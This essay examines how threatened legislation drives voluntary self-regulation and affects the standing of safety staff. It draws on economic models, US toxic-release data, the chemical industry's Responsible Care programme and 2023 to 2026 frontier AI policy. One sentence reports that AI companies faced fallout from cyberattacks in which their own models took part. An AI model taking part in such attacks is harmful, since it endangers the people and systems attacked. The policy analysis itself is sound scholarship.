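# Regulatory Threats, Corporate Self-Regulation and the Standing of Safety Staff

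## Regulatory threats, voluntary rules and safety staff

Self-regulation is when a firm or an industry sets rules for its own conduct without legal compulsion. Companies often do this to avoid a law they expect. European makers of PVC, a common plastic, wrote their own recycling rules when they faced the prospect of EU legislation. Europe's paper companies, which were already subject to legislation, also adopted voluntary rules when a stricter version threatened. Héritier and Eckert (2008) compared the two industries in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* and concluded that the threat of legislation had prompted both to act. Once the voluntary rules had forestalled legislation, public authorities had only weak control over how the companies carried out those rules.

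A similar bargain exists in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made a series of voluntary commitments, public promises to follow rules that no law requires. Some people at these companies, as at social media firms and advertisers, argue for safety, privacy or user protection because it is their job or because they believe in it. These internal advocates have their own interest in the threat of a law, because it may give them an argument that their executives will listen to.

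### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the possibility that the state will impose rules if private actors fail to regulate themselves the "shadow of hierarchy". "Hierarchy" here means legislative and executive decision, a usage that Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, take from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Scharpf wanted to explain why parties with different interests so often coordinate well when neither a market nor a chain of command makes them do it. His article *Games Real Actors Could Play* attributes this to the setting in which they negotiate, either a hierarchical organisation or a network of cooperative relationships. That setting widens the room for deals that raise the parties' joint welfare ("positive coordination") and discourages each party from pushing burdens onto the others ("negative coordination").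 Kazama, a Japanese scholar of public policy who has traced the concept's later career, describes the shadow of hierarchy, in which someone could give an order but need not, as Scharpf's condition for such negotiation to work.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl applied the idea to the European Union and treated the bargain as an incomplete contract. A government lets an industry make policy because the industry knows more; officials could not have worked out the technical side of recycling plastic and paper by themselves. But no contract covers every contingency, and the industry may do less than it promised. The government can then monitor the industry or threaten legislation again. How well the threat works depends partly on whether government departments agree. In the recycling cases, the Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation,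 and Héritier and Lehmkuhl judge that this split made the threat less credible. A credible threat here means one that the firm thinks is likely enough, and harmful enough, to act on.

The studies they introduce have mixed findings. Self-regulation in plastics achieved little once its implementation was no longer under the shadow of hierarchy, whereas the paper companies, under equally little control, had strong market incentives to deliver. The European "social dialogue" between employers and unions depended heavily on the shadow and still produced rather ineffective governance. In competition policy, Lehmkuhl attributed the gains in effectiveness to the Commission's own strategic manoeuvring, not to the shadow.

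Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse place such arrangements on a continuum, which Wolf, Collin and Coni-Zimmer (2017) summarise in *Legitimization of Private and Public Regulation*. The state's role shrinks from delegation to private actors, through public–private co-regulation, to private self-regulation. Wolf and colleagues add that some public "shadowing" is always present, because a state could at least in theory step in. That is hard to deny, but a constant shadow cannot explain why a firm adopts a rule one year and drops it three years later. The regulatory threat does vary. It is the prospect of new law or enforcement that a firm believes its own conduct can affect.

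### Voluntary rules, shared rules and laws

Under self-regulation, the company or its trade association writes the rule and can withdraw it. Under co-regulation, public and private actors write the rule together. Héritier and Lehmkuhl place "regulated self-regulation" between the two, with private actors making the policy within a framework set by legislation. An enacted law differs from all three because a company that wants it changed has to persuade a legislature or a court, whereas it can change its own policy internally.

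A threatened law also differs from one that will pass whatever firms do. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe legislators who threaten adverse legislation unless firms change their behaviour, and stress that such threats are a matter of probability. Suppose one company puts the chance of a law at 90 percent whatever it does. It has good reason to prepare for the law but none to try to prevent it. A second company puts the chance at 40 percent and thinks a respectable voluntary code would cut it to 15 percent. For this company, the code may be worth adopting.

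In the year before the vote, an outsider could hardly tell the two companies apart, since both would be publishing policies and hiring compliance staff. After the vote, the first company's preparations become legal duties, while the second company's law never passes and only habit, market pressure or fear of another bill keeps its code in force. Real cases are often mixed, because a law may be certain to pass while its strictness is undecided. The firm's conduct can then affect the law's content even if it can't affect the vote.

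### Two claims that need separate evidence

One claim about regulatory threats is that they make firms adopt voluntary rules. Another is that they strengthen internal advocates, who gain budget, access to decision-makers, and authority. The reasoning behind the second claim is that an employee who used to ask for a slower product launch on grounds of conscience can now argue that it would help avoid legislation, which may persuade an executive who ignored the moral argument.

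But a regulatory threat that produces a voluntary rule does not necessarily strengthen safety staff. For example, a company that learns of a bill on safety testing could have its lawyers and lobbyists draft a public policy listing the tests it already runs. The chief executive could announce the policy, and the bill could stall, without anyone consulting the head of safety. Her team would be the same size as before, and she would still be unable to hold back a launch. In the European cases, industry associations reached the agreements, so much of the bargaining took place outside individual firms.

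She can end up worse off than before. Once the bill is gone, her colleagues may regard the matter as settled and point to the policy whenever she objects. The policy has then become symbolic compliance, meaning offices, documents and reports that display compliance without changing what the firm does. A threat can also strengthen the advocates without producing any self-regulation. For example, a company that fears an enforcement action may quietly give its privacy lawyers a veto over new products and publish no rule.

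A recent episode shows how far a company's treatment of staff can diverge from its written promises. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that includes a promise to set up internal oversight teams. In October, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, three researchers at OpenAI, one of the signatories, said that the company had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back AI safety work. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. The episode is also weak evidence about the effect of regulatory threats, because the administration behind the accord was publicly stating its reluctance to regulate.

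### What the staff do, and how to measure their standing

Safety staff at a frontier AI developer test models for dangerous capabilities, such as assistance with cyberattacks, study whether the models behave as intended, and check the safeguards before a release. Some help write the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Privacy staff review what personal data a product collects and what the company does with it, and answer regulators' questions. Trust-and-safety staff, who work mostly at online platforms, write and enforce the rules against harassment, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. The work of all three groups costs money and sometimes delays products, and it is hard to defend when budgets are set because much of its benefit is the harm it prevents.

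Headcount is usually the easiest measure of safety staff's standing to find, but it should be compared with the size of the company. If a safety team grows from 20 people to 30 while the company's workforce triples, the team's share of staff halves. Headcount is also easy to inflate, since a company can reclassify engineers as safety staff without changing their work.

Computing power matters mainly in AI. Researchers who study large models need the same chips that the product teams want, so their share of the chips works like a budget. A large team without chips can do little of the research it exists for. Announcements are poor evidence of that share. The computing time the researchers received is a better measure, but outsiders seldom see that figure.

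A reporting line shows whom the head of a team answers to, and whether bad news can reach the board without passing through the executive whose product is under review. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a design in which each signatory designates an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and an outside auditor. This gives the team access to the board, but the team gains authority only if the committee acts on what it hears. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official quoted by KSL, doubts that either group would be safe from undue pressure.

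The power to delay a release comes closest to authority, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. A company that has never delayed a launch may have a safety team without power, or it may have product managers who fix problems early because they know the team could stop them. A delay alone also proves little, because products are delayed for many reasons. The most convincing evidence would be a documented case in which safety staff objected, commercial staff wanted to go ahead, and the objection prevailed.

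The measures can also move in opposite directions. A company might double its safety team but, in the same reorganisation, place it two levels further from the chief executive. The team's budget would rise while its access fell, so a statement that safety staff "gained influence" would be wrong, or at least too vague to check.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Regulatory threats rarely come without other pressures on companies. According to KSL, in the weeks around the September 2026 accord, AI companies were dealing with the fallout from cyberattacks in which their own models had taken part. An Anthropic engineer had resigned and called for a pause in development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had then called for a slower pace. Some critics read those calls as an attempt to please investors before the companies listed their shares, and before midterm elections that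 might turn politics against the industry. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said it had opened an investigation. A company that enlarged its safety team that autumn could have been responding to a scandal, its own employees, its future shareholders or the government, and readers of its press release could not have told which.

Comparing industries can rule out some explanations for why they adopt voluntary rules. The PVC and paper industries both adopted such rules, and both faced a threat of legislation. Campaigns by non-governmental organisations put political pressure on the PVC industry but played no important part in the paper industry, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Two industries are a small sample, and the reasoning would fail if paper companies had some further motive of their own, but comparing them is still better than inferring one industry's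 motives from its public statements.

Successful threats are also hard to identify because they leave no statute behind. In the legislative record, a bill that companies forestalled looks much like one that never had the votes. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the companies believed at the time, such as internal documents or a policy whose drafting closely followed the bill's progress. Private governance can also prepare the ground for government action, as in cases Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe, so a law that follows a voluntary code does not show that the code was a failed attempt to prevent it.

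The most useful cases are therefore those in which one pressure changes and the others stay the same. If a regulatory threat disappears while the market and the public mood stay much the same, we can learn something about the threat's effect from what happens to the voluntary rules and the staff who work on them.

### The US federal stance on AI, 2023 to 2026

For American AI developers the federal part of the threat has changed with the government of the day. The main dates are these:

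- **30 October 2023.** President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. Federal policy in this period included requirements for AI developers to share safety test results with the government.
- **20 January 2025.** President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, a date that NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* confirms. His administration also cancelled the requirements to share test results.
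- **11 December 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and makes some federal broadband money conditional on a state's AI laws. It also calls for a proposal to Congress for federal preemption, meaning a national law or order that displaces the laws of the states. The proposal would have to spare some subjects, among them child safety.
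- **2 June 2026.** A further order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the original proposal had been 90 days. Officials were to design the scheme together with developers, which resembles co-regulation, but nobody has to join, and the section that creates it rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.
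- **29 September 2026.** Trump and the six companies signed the accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.
- **3 November 2026.** Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. The new Congress sits from January 2027, and Trump keeps his veto, so almost any AI statute would still need his support.

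## Why a firm would restrain itself to avoid a law

Since the 1990s, economists have studied how a company should respond to the chance of a law, mostly with polluting factories in mind. The firm in their models cares only about profit and has no safety staff. It adopts a voluntary rule only if the rule costs less than the legal burden it can expect to avoid.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cost a firm 100 units of money and has a 50% chance of passing in the current legislative session. The firm can cut that chance to 20% by running a voluntary programme that costs 20 units. Without the programme, the firm's expected cost is 50 units. With it, the firm expects to lose 20 units to the law and spends 20 on the programme, for a total of 40, so it adopts the programme.

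By the next session, the probability of the law has fallen to 0.15, and the programme would cut it only to 0.05. The expected saving is now 10 and the programme still costs 20, so the firm drops it. This can happen even if nobody at the firm has changed their mind about the harm the programme was meant to prevent.

The likelihood of a law is not enough to justify a self-regulation programme. If the law would cost the firm 100 and the programme only cuts its probability from 95 percent to 90, the expected saving is 5, so the firm won't pay 20 for the programme.

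### What survives when the threat fades

Stopping the programme saves the firm the full 20 only if the programme costs 20 every session. Suppose the firm spent 16 on new equipment, which costs 4 a session to run. By the second session, it cannot recover the 16. Continuing would cost 4 against a saving of 10, so the firm keeps the programme. A competitor that never bought the equipment would have to pay all 20, so it would not start. Both firms face the same weak threat, but they behave differently because one bought the equipment when the threat was strong.

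If the threat disappears altogether, the programme saves the firm nothing, so even a cost of 4 is too much. The firm then switches the equipment off, unless it also cuts waste or pleases customers, or removing it would cost more than keeping it.

Measures that a firm has already paid for, such as a rebuilt production line, a reformulated recipe or a safeguard built into a product, are likely to outlast the threat of regulation. Firms will probably be quicker to cut what they pay for every year, such as salaries, outside audits and computing time. Most of a safety team's cost is salaries and computing time, so the team is more exposed to cuts than the tools it has already built. A public promise can protect recurring measures if customers or employees would punish the firm for breaking it, because the firm then has to weigh that punishment against the money it would save.

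### Citizens who must pay to organise

The example takes for granted that a voluntary programme makes a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2000, explained why it might. Their explanation is that political action costs citizens time and money. The model has three stages:

1. Firms choose how far to cut their pollution voluntarily.
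2. Citizens, who buy the firms' product and also suffer from the pollution, observe the cut and decide whether to organise. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them and agree on what to demand. If they organise, they also spend money on lobbying, and the firms lobby against them. The two lobbying efforts together determine how much further the law makes the firms cut.
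3. The firms produce and sell their goods, with costs that depend on the total of the voluntary and compulsory cuts.

Maxwell and colleagues solve the model backwards. The firms can work out what citizens would gain by organising and what it would cost them, so they look for the smallest voluntary cut that will keep citizens from organising. That cut must be worth at least as much to citizens as the larger total cut they would get by organising, minus the costs of organising and lobbying. It can be smaller than the cut the law would impose because citizens get it without those costs. The firms save the cost of the additional cut and don't have to pay lobbyists.

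The result depends on how much it costs citizens to organise. If the cost is very high, citizens never enter politics and the firms do nothing. At intermediate costs, the firms cut pollution enough to forestall the law, and they cut more as organising gets cheaper. At very low costs, the firms may have to cut so much to keep citizens out of politics that fighting the law is cheaper, and voluntary cuts then fall to zero. Maxwell and colleagues also tested the main prediction, that firms restrain themselves more as the threat grows, on toxic emissions in US states.

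The model assumes that the voluntary cut is binding. Firms might make it so by building it into their machinery, or by selling an environmental group the right to decide how they log a forest. According to a footnote in the paper, a restraint that does not bind has no commitment value, and therefore no strategic effect. Citizens who expected the firms to reverse the cut once the threat of a law had passed would have no reason to refrain from pushing for one. The model can therefore explain why firms adopt restraints, but it assumes that they do not later abandon them, so it applies poorly to a policy document that a company can rewrite next month.

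### Bargaining with a regulator

Sometimes the firm can negotiate with an official instead of guessing what citizens will tolerate. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm that bargain over a voluntary cut in pollution, knowing that the legislature may impose one if they fail to agree. The firm refuses any agreement that would cost it more than it expects to lose from legislation, and the regulator refuses any that would be worse for society than taking a chance on the legislature. Usually many agreements are acceptable to both, and the one they reach depends on their relative bargaining power.

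*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses simple functions in which a cut of size z is worth z to the public and costs the industry z². The best law would require a cut of 0.5, which would cost the industry 0.25. If that law has an even chance of passing, the industry expects to lose 0.125 and will agree to any cut up to about 0.35. A regulator who counts the industry's costs as well as the public's benefits would accept as little as about 0.15. Without an agreement, the average cut would be 0.25, half of what the law requires. An agreement can therefore produce a larger cut than this average if the regulator's bargaining position is strong, or a smaller one if it is weak. Segerson and Miceli reached the same general conclusion, that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment depending on bargaining power and the seriousness of the threat.

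### Uncertain threats

Lyon and Maxwell found that a threat can produce much voluntary action without being strong and credible, contrary to what economists and policymakers generally hold. In their model, an environmental group can pay a cost k to bring a bill, which then passes with probability p. The group stays out of politics if its expected gain from the bill is no larger than k. If the law would require a cut of 0.5, the industry can keep the group out with a voluntary cut of 0.5 − k/p. The table sets k at 0.05 and shows the industry's best choice for three values of p.

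| Chance that the bill passes | Cut that keeps the group out | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.030 | Restrain itself slightly |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing and take the risk |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Restrain itself a lot |

At 12 percent, the group has little hope of winning, so a token effort by the industry is enough to keep it from fighting for the law. At 50 percent, the group would have to receive four-fifths of what the law would give it, and the industry prefers to risk the law. At 90 percent, the law is so likely that the industry would rather adopt a slightly weaker version voluntarily. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that a political issue might therefore produce an early burst of voluntary action, a quiet period as the law becomes more likely, and a second burst shortly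 before it passes. An observer who saw voluntary programmes disappear in the middle period could easily conclude, wrongly, that the threat had weakened.

Firms may also be unsure how much it would cost their opponents to organise. Lyon and Maxwell simulated greater uncertainty by keeping the average organising cost fixed and making very low and very high costs more likely. With an average cost of 0.17, the industry's best voluntary cut rose from 0.32 to 0.37, because it became worth insuring against a group that could organise cheaply. With an average of 0.05, the best cut fell from 0.45 to 0.39. The lowest-cost group could then organise for free, and only the full legal requirement would have kept it from doing so, so the industry aimed to deter only the highest-cost group. More uncertainty can therefore raise or lower voluntary action, so the vagueness of a threat is not enough to explain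 a firm's restraint or to rule out the threat as its cause.

### When restraint invites stricter demands

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the proposed law is equally strict whatever the firms have already done. But a real regulator may learn from what firms do. If a company has insisted that it can't afford to cut its emissions by a third, and then does so voluntarily within a year, officials may ask for two-thirds. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a firm that expects it has a reason to do less than it could.

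In the illustrative calculation, the firm expects to pay 20 plus 0.2 times the cost of the law if it has a programme, and 50 if it does not. If the programme's success persuades legislators that the industry could bear a stricter law, the programme still saves the firm money as long as that law would cost it less than 150. Above 150, the firm does better to forgo the programme and avoid revealing what it can do.

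Maxwell and colleagues describe an effect in the opposite direction. Once firms have made a voluntary cut, citizens care less about the next one and spend less on lobbying for it, while the firms find it more expensive and resist harder. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the regulator already knows. If officials have a good estimate of the industry's costs, they learn little from a voluntary programme, and it mostly reduces public pressure for further cuts. They may learn a lot if they know much less than the industry does, as is usual with a new technology.

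Firms sometimes adopt voluntary programmes to encourage regulation rather than avoid it. Denicolò (2008), in *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*, showed why a firm that can comply cheaply might do more than the law requires. By proving to the regulator that compliance is affordable, the firm can bring on a stricter law that hurts its competitors more than itself.

### Several firms

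Most industries contain several firms, and a law would bind all of them. Suppose four identical firms would each lose 100 to the law, and that if all four adopt the programme the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, as before. Each firm that joins contributes a quarter of the fall, or 0.075. Joining reduces a firm's expected loss by 7.5 but costs it 20, so no firm joins, whatever it expects the others to do, although each would be 10 better off if they all did. This is free riding, which means benefiting from other firms' restraint without bearing its cost.

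The calculation changes if legislators will reconsider the bill only when every firm takes part. If three firms have joined, the fourth can lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, which is worth 30 to it, so it joins. But if each firm expects the others to stay out, staying out is best for each of them. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern. A firm won't restrain itself as much as the firms would jointly choose, but it will accept a lower level of restraint if it knows its contribution is decisive. Firms can therefore forestall a law without coordinating, but under fewer conditions. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let firms agree on pollution limits through their trade associations, even though similar agreements on prices would be illegal.

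Now suppose the programme needs only three of the four firms to succeed. Those three each pay 20 and save 30, while the fourth saves 30 and pays nothing. None of the three wants to leave, because the programme would then fail. Identical firms therefore make unequal efforts, and each would prefer to be the one that stays out.

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, found a related result in a model of financial reporting. Two firms compete for one investor's capital, and each decides in advance how accurate its public reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to always correct. A regulator can force both to be fully accurate, but investors bear the cost, so it acts only if they would gain more than they pay. When regulation is expensive compared with the size of the market, the firms can avoid it by making equal, modest improvements in accuracy.

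When regulation costs less, the firms have to reveal more to prevent it, and they no longer make equal effort. If both firms' reports are fairly accurate and both contain good news, the investor puts everything into the firm with the more reliable report. Each firm therefore gains by being slightly more accurate than the other. In the stable outcome, one firm reveals a lot and the other reveals little, and the vaguer firm gets the money whenever the more open one has to report bad news. In risky markets, where an investment is more likely to fail than to succeed, the open firm does worse than the vague one, and neither wants to go first. Suijs and Wielhouwer mention an attempt to write disclosure rules for Dutch property funds. The regulator asked for 75 percent of the funds to take part, but some were keener than others, and after five years they still had no general agreement.

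If this model is right, a regulator who wants self-regulation may need only the market leaders to sign. A company's restraint would also be weak evidence that it cares more than a competitor that does nothing, because both may be responding to the same threat, with the competitor free riding.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

All these models assume that people who want a law become less keen on it when firms act voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using survey experiments on voters, government officials and environmental activists, whom they reached with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. The questions, listed in the paper's *Supporting Information*, covered six environmental issues, and the researchers constructed both "deep" and "shallow" programmes.

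Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they should be harder to satisfy with a modest offer than voters who rarely think about the subject.

If the public responds mainly to full participation, as in that last finding, each firm has less reason to free ride, because its decision can determine whether the programme succeeds. But a single firm that refuses can then ruin the programme for everyone else. The finding also does not fit easily with Suijs and Wielhouwer, whose regulator calculates what investors gain and is content if one firm does most of the work. An industry that needs to satisfy an expert agency might manage with a few volunteers, while one that fears a popular campaign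 probably needs every firm to join.

The experiments are better evidence about attitudes than about laws. Answering a survey takes little effort, whereas the citizens in the models have to decide whether to spend time and money. In a real campaign, supporters of the law would also tell voters what the voluntary programme leaves out. Other experiments have found that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring the change can rise, though the effects differ by political orientation. Some people may take the announcement as a sign that the problem is real and that a solution is affordable.

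### Is the public better off?

The firm in the illustrative calculation gained 10 from its programme, but whether the public gained depends on how much harm the programme prevents compared with the law. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth 150 and the programme prevents harm worth 30. Without the programme, the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the public can expect a benefit of 75. With the programme, there is a 20 percent chance of the law and an 80 percent chance of the programme alone, so the expected benefit falls to 54. The public is worse off by 21. The programme would have to prevent harm worth about 56 for the public to break even.

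Maxwell and colleagues argue that the public cannot lose in this way, because citizens would organise if the firms offered too little. Their proof starts with citizens who do organise. They are better off if the firms have already made a voluntary cut, because the total cut ends up larger and the citizens spend less on lobbying. Firms that forestall the law offer a cut just large enough that citizens do as well by not organising as they would by organising after it. Citizens must therefore be better off than if they had organised against firms that had done nothing. The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little influence on how effective the other side's is.

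The argument is sound, but the benefit it identifies is narrower than it may appear. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, suppose that organising a campaign costs the environmental group 0.17 and the bill has a 90 percent chance of passing. The law would produce an average cut of 0.45, but the industry can forestall it with a cut of about 0.31. The group is still slightly better off, because 0.45 minus the 0.17 it would have spent leaves only 0.28. Its whole gain comes from not having to campaign. People who live near the factory but would never have paid for the campaign have no say in the bargain, and they lose by it because they get a cut of 0.31 instead of the 0.45 they could have expected.

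The gain also depends on the cut lasting. If the benefits arrive evenly over time and the group can't revive its campaign, the industry has to keep its promise for at least nine-tenths of the period that the law would have covered. Otherwise the group would have done better to fight for the law. Outsiders must also be able to check that the promise is being kept. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, an article on how corporate action affects public opinion, similarly notes in its introduction that any welfare gains may be smaller than those from government regulation and require a genuine effort by firms, as opposed to "greenwashing". In Europe's PVC industry, neither lasting cuts nor outside checks were secure once voluntary rules had forestalled legislation.

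The case for relying on a threat is strongest when enforcing a law would be expensive and firms have their own reasons to do more than the minimum. Suijs and Wielhouwer found that this can happen in less risky markets. One of the two firms may choose full disclosure because it expects to report good news and attract capital, which gives investors more information than was needed to deter the regulator. Investors are then better off under the threat than under the law, since nobody has to pay for enforcement. In riskier markets, the firms disclose just enough to deter the regulator, and investors are no better off than they would be under the law.

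Even a good voluntary programme can be delayed. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a firm that faces a regulator and activists who can organise a boycott. The firm restrains itself to forestall public regulation, while the activists keep boycotting to make regulation more likely. Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. When harm accumulates while everyone waits to see whether the firm will act, the harm from the delay can outweigh the savings.

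## Industrial pollution: did threatened firms clean up?

American factories sharply reduced their releases of toxic chemicals in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Maxwell and colleagues tested their model of regulatory threats on 17 of these chemicals, whose total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They argued that regulation could not explain the fall because the chemicals were unregulated at the time.

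### Toxic releases in the American states

The figures exist because a 1986 law made manufacturers above a certain size report their releases of several hundred chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first year's data in June 1989. The law didn't require anyone to release less, but it made it much easier for campaigners to find out what a local plant was putting into the air and water. In the model, the threat is usually stronger when campaigning is easier.

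Maxwell and colleagues could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so as a proxy they used the number of people per thousand residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two large conservation groups. Members presumably care more than most people about pollution and are already organised, so they could more easily start a campaign for a new law. Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. To measure pollution, the researchers divided each state's releases by the value of the goods shipped by the seven industries most responsible, so that a state would not look clean just because it had few factories.

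Pollution can also affect membership. People may join a conservation group because the local river is dirty, or people who care about rivers may move to cleaner states. To account for this, the researchers first predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, such as how many residents had a degree and how many had voted Republican in 1988. They then tested whether states with higher predicted membership had lower releases, after allowing for population, income, land and water area, the size of the polluting industries and the year.

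Threatened firms did clean up. Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5 percent of the average. A state one standard deviation above the mean in membership would have released about 7 percent less. This result is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. The difference is also small, equal to about nine months of the general trend, which lowered the release rate by about 9 percent of the average every year regardless of a state's membership.

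The threat may also have caused part of the trend, if publishing the data frightened firms everywhere. Maxwell and colleagues think it did, but they acknowledge that they can't test this directly because there are no data from before the law.

The proxy is the weak point, because states with many graduates and few Republican voters differ from other states in more than their conservation groups. They may also have stricter inspectors, juries that are harder on polluters, or chemical plants that make cleaner products. The two-step method gives the right answer only if education and voting affect pollution solely through membership. That is hard to believe of voting, since voters also choose the officials who enforce existing laws. The researchers acknowledge that their proxy may partly reflect how strictly a state would enforce federal rules, but a firm that cleans up because it fears inspection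 under an existing law is not trying to forestall a new one.

Pressure from investors may also have led firms to cut emissions. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study in which the stock value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day the EPA first released the data, and another in which the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their industry peers. They read both findings as signs of a stronger regulatory threat. But shareholders might also dislike toxic releases because of lawsuits, wasted materials or bad publicity, and a falling share price gives a chief executive a reason to act even if legislators are not interested.

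In February 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies that ignored this "33/50 Program" faced no penalty. Releases of the 17 chemicals nevertheless fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. Firms may have taken the programme as a sign of which chemicals the government would regulate next. However, the EPA had not picked the 17 at random, and they may have been easier to replace. Congress had also amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require standards for a long list of toxic air pollutants, including benzene and toluene, both among the 17. A firm that cut its benzene emissions in 1992 may have been preparing for a rule it knew was coming.

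The gap between clean and dirty states narrowed everywhere except in Montana, where the release rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising was still too difficult there, in a state that the Anaconda Copper company had long dominated. This is plausible, but it explains a single state after the fact. Their model also allows the opposite exception, in which campaigners in a state such as California are so well organised that firms expect regulation whatever they do and stop restraining themselves. A theory that allows both exceptions is hard to refute with state averages. The data do support the more modest conclusion that polluters released less where environmental politics was stronger.

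### Responsible Care

Chemical companies were also running a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, in those years. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by starting the programme in 1989, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents.

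Trade associations that impose costs on their members risk losing them, because a company that leaves still benefits from much of the association's lobbying. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies, found that associations had imposed such costs only in industries that citizens and government regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. People who read about a chemical spill tend to blame "the chemical industry", so one careless company can damage the reputation of the rest.

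The shared reputation also creates the programme's problems, which Lenox lists as adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Adverse selection means the dirtiest companies may be the keenest to join, because they gain most from a respectable label. Moral hazard means a company may do less than it promised once it has the label, if nobody checks. In *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham (1994) called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated but found similar collective-action problems.

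King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the American programme worked. Some scholars expected membership to spread good practice even without punishment, because companies copy their peers and come to take shared norms for granted. Others expected companies to exploit a scheme without sanctions. Using data for 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox compared each firm's toxic releases with the level expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

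Later research on individual plants reached a similar result for pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that a plant whose owner belonged to Responsible Care released about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than it would have otherwise. In a companion study, however, they found that membership made accidents less likely, possibly because explosions attract wide attention and the company pays for much of the damage, whereas few people notice if a plant's routine emissions are a little higher than its owner promised.

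These comparisons test the programme but provide little evidence about the effect of the threat, because members and non-members faced the same pressure from Congress and an angry public. If that pressure had made every chemical company cut its releases by the same amount, the comparisons would have shown no difference between the two groups. Releases did fall across the industry. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

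Companies can use even a weak programme to answer critics. According to an article that Maxwell and colleagues cite, Union Carbide gave Responsible Care as a reason for refusing to adopt stricter environmental practices. The association also reduced outsiders' role over time. A former member of its public advisory panel recalls in *Environmental Ethics*, an online essay, that the panel was gone by the end of 2000 and that its short-lived successor ended in 2006. He thinks corporate self-regulation can achieve part of what government regulation would, but that this is far from enough.

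By 2002 the industry was telling its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation. On this view, the threat has to continue after companies have signed up, because it substitutes for the missing sanctions.

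### Plastics and paper in Europe

Héritier and Eckert studied two recycling agreements where the regulatory threat did not continue. Once it had passed, the PVC agreement achieved little, but the paper companies still had market reasons to deliver on theirs.

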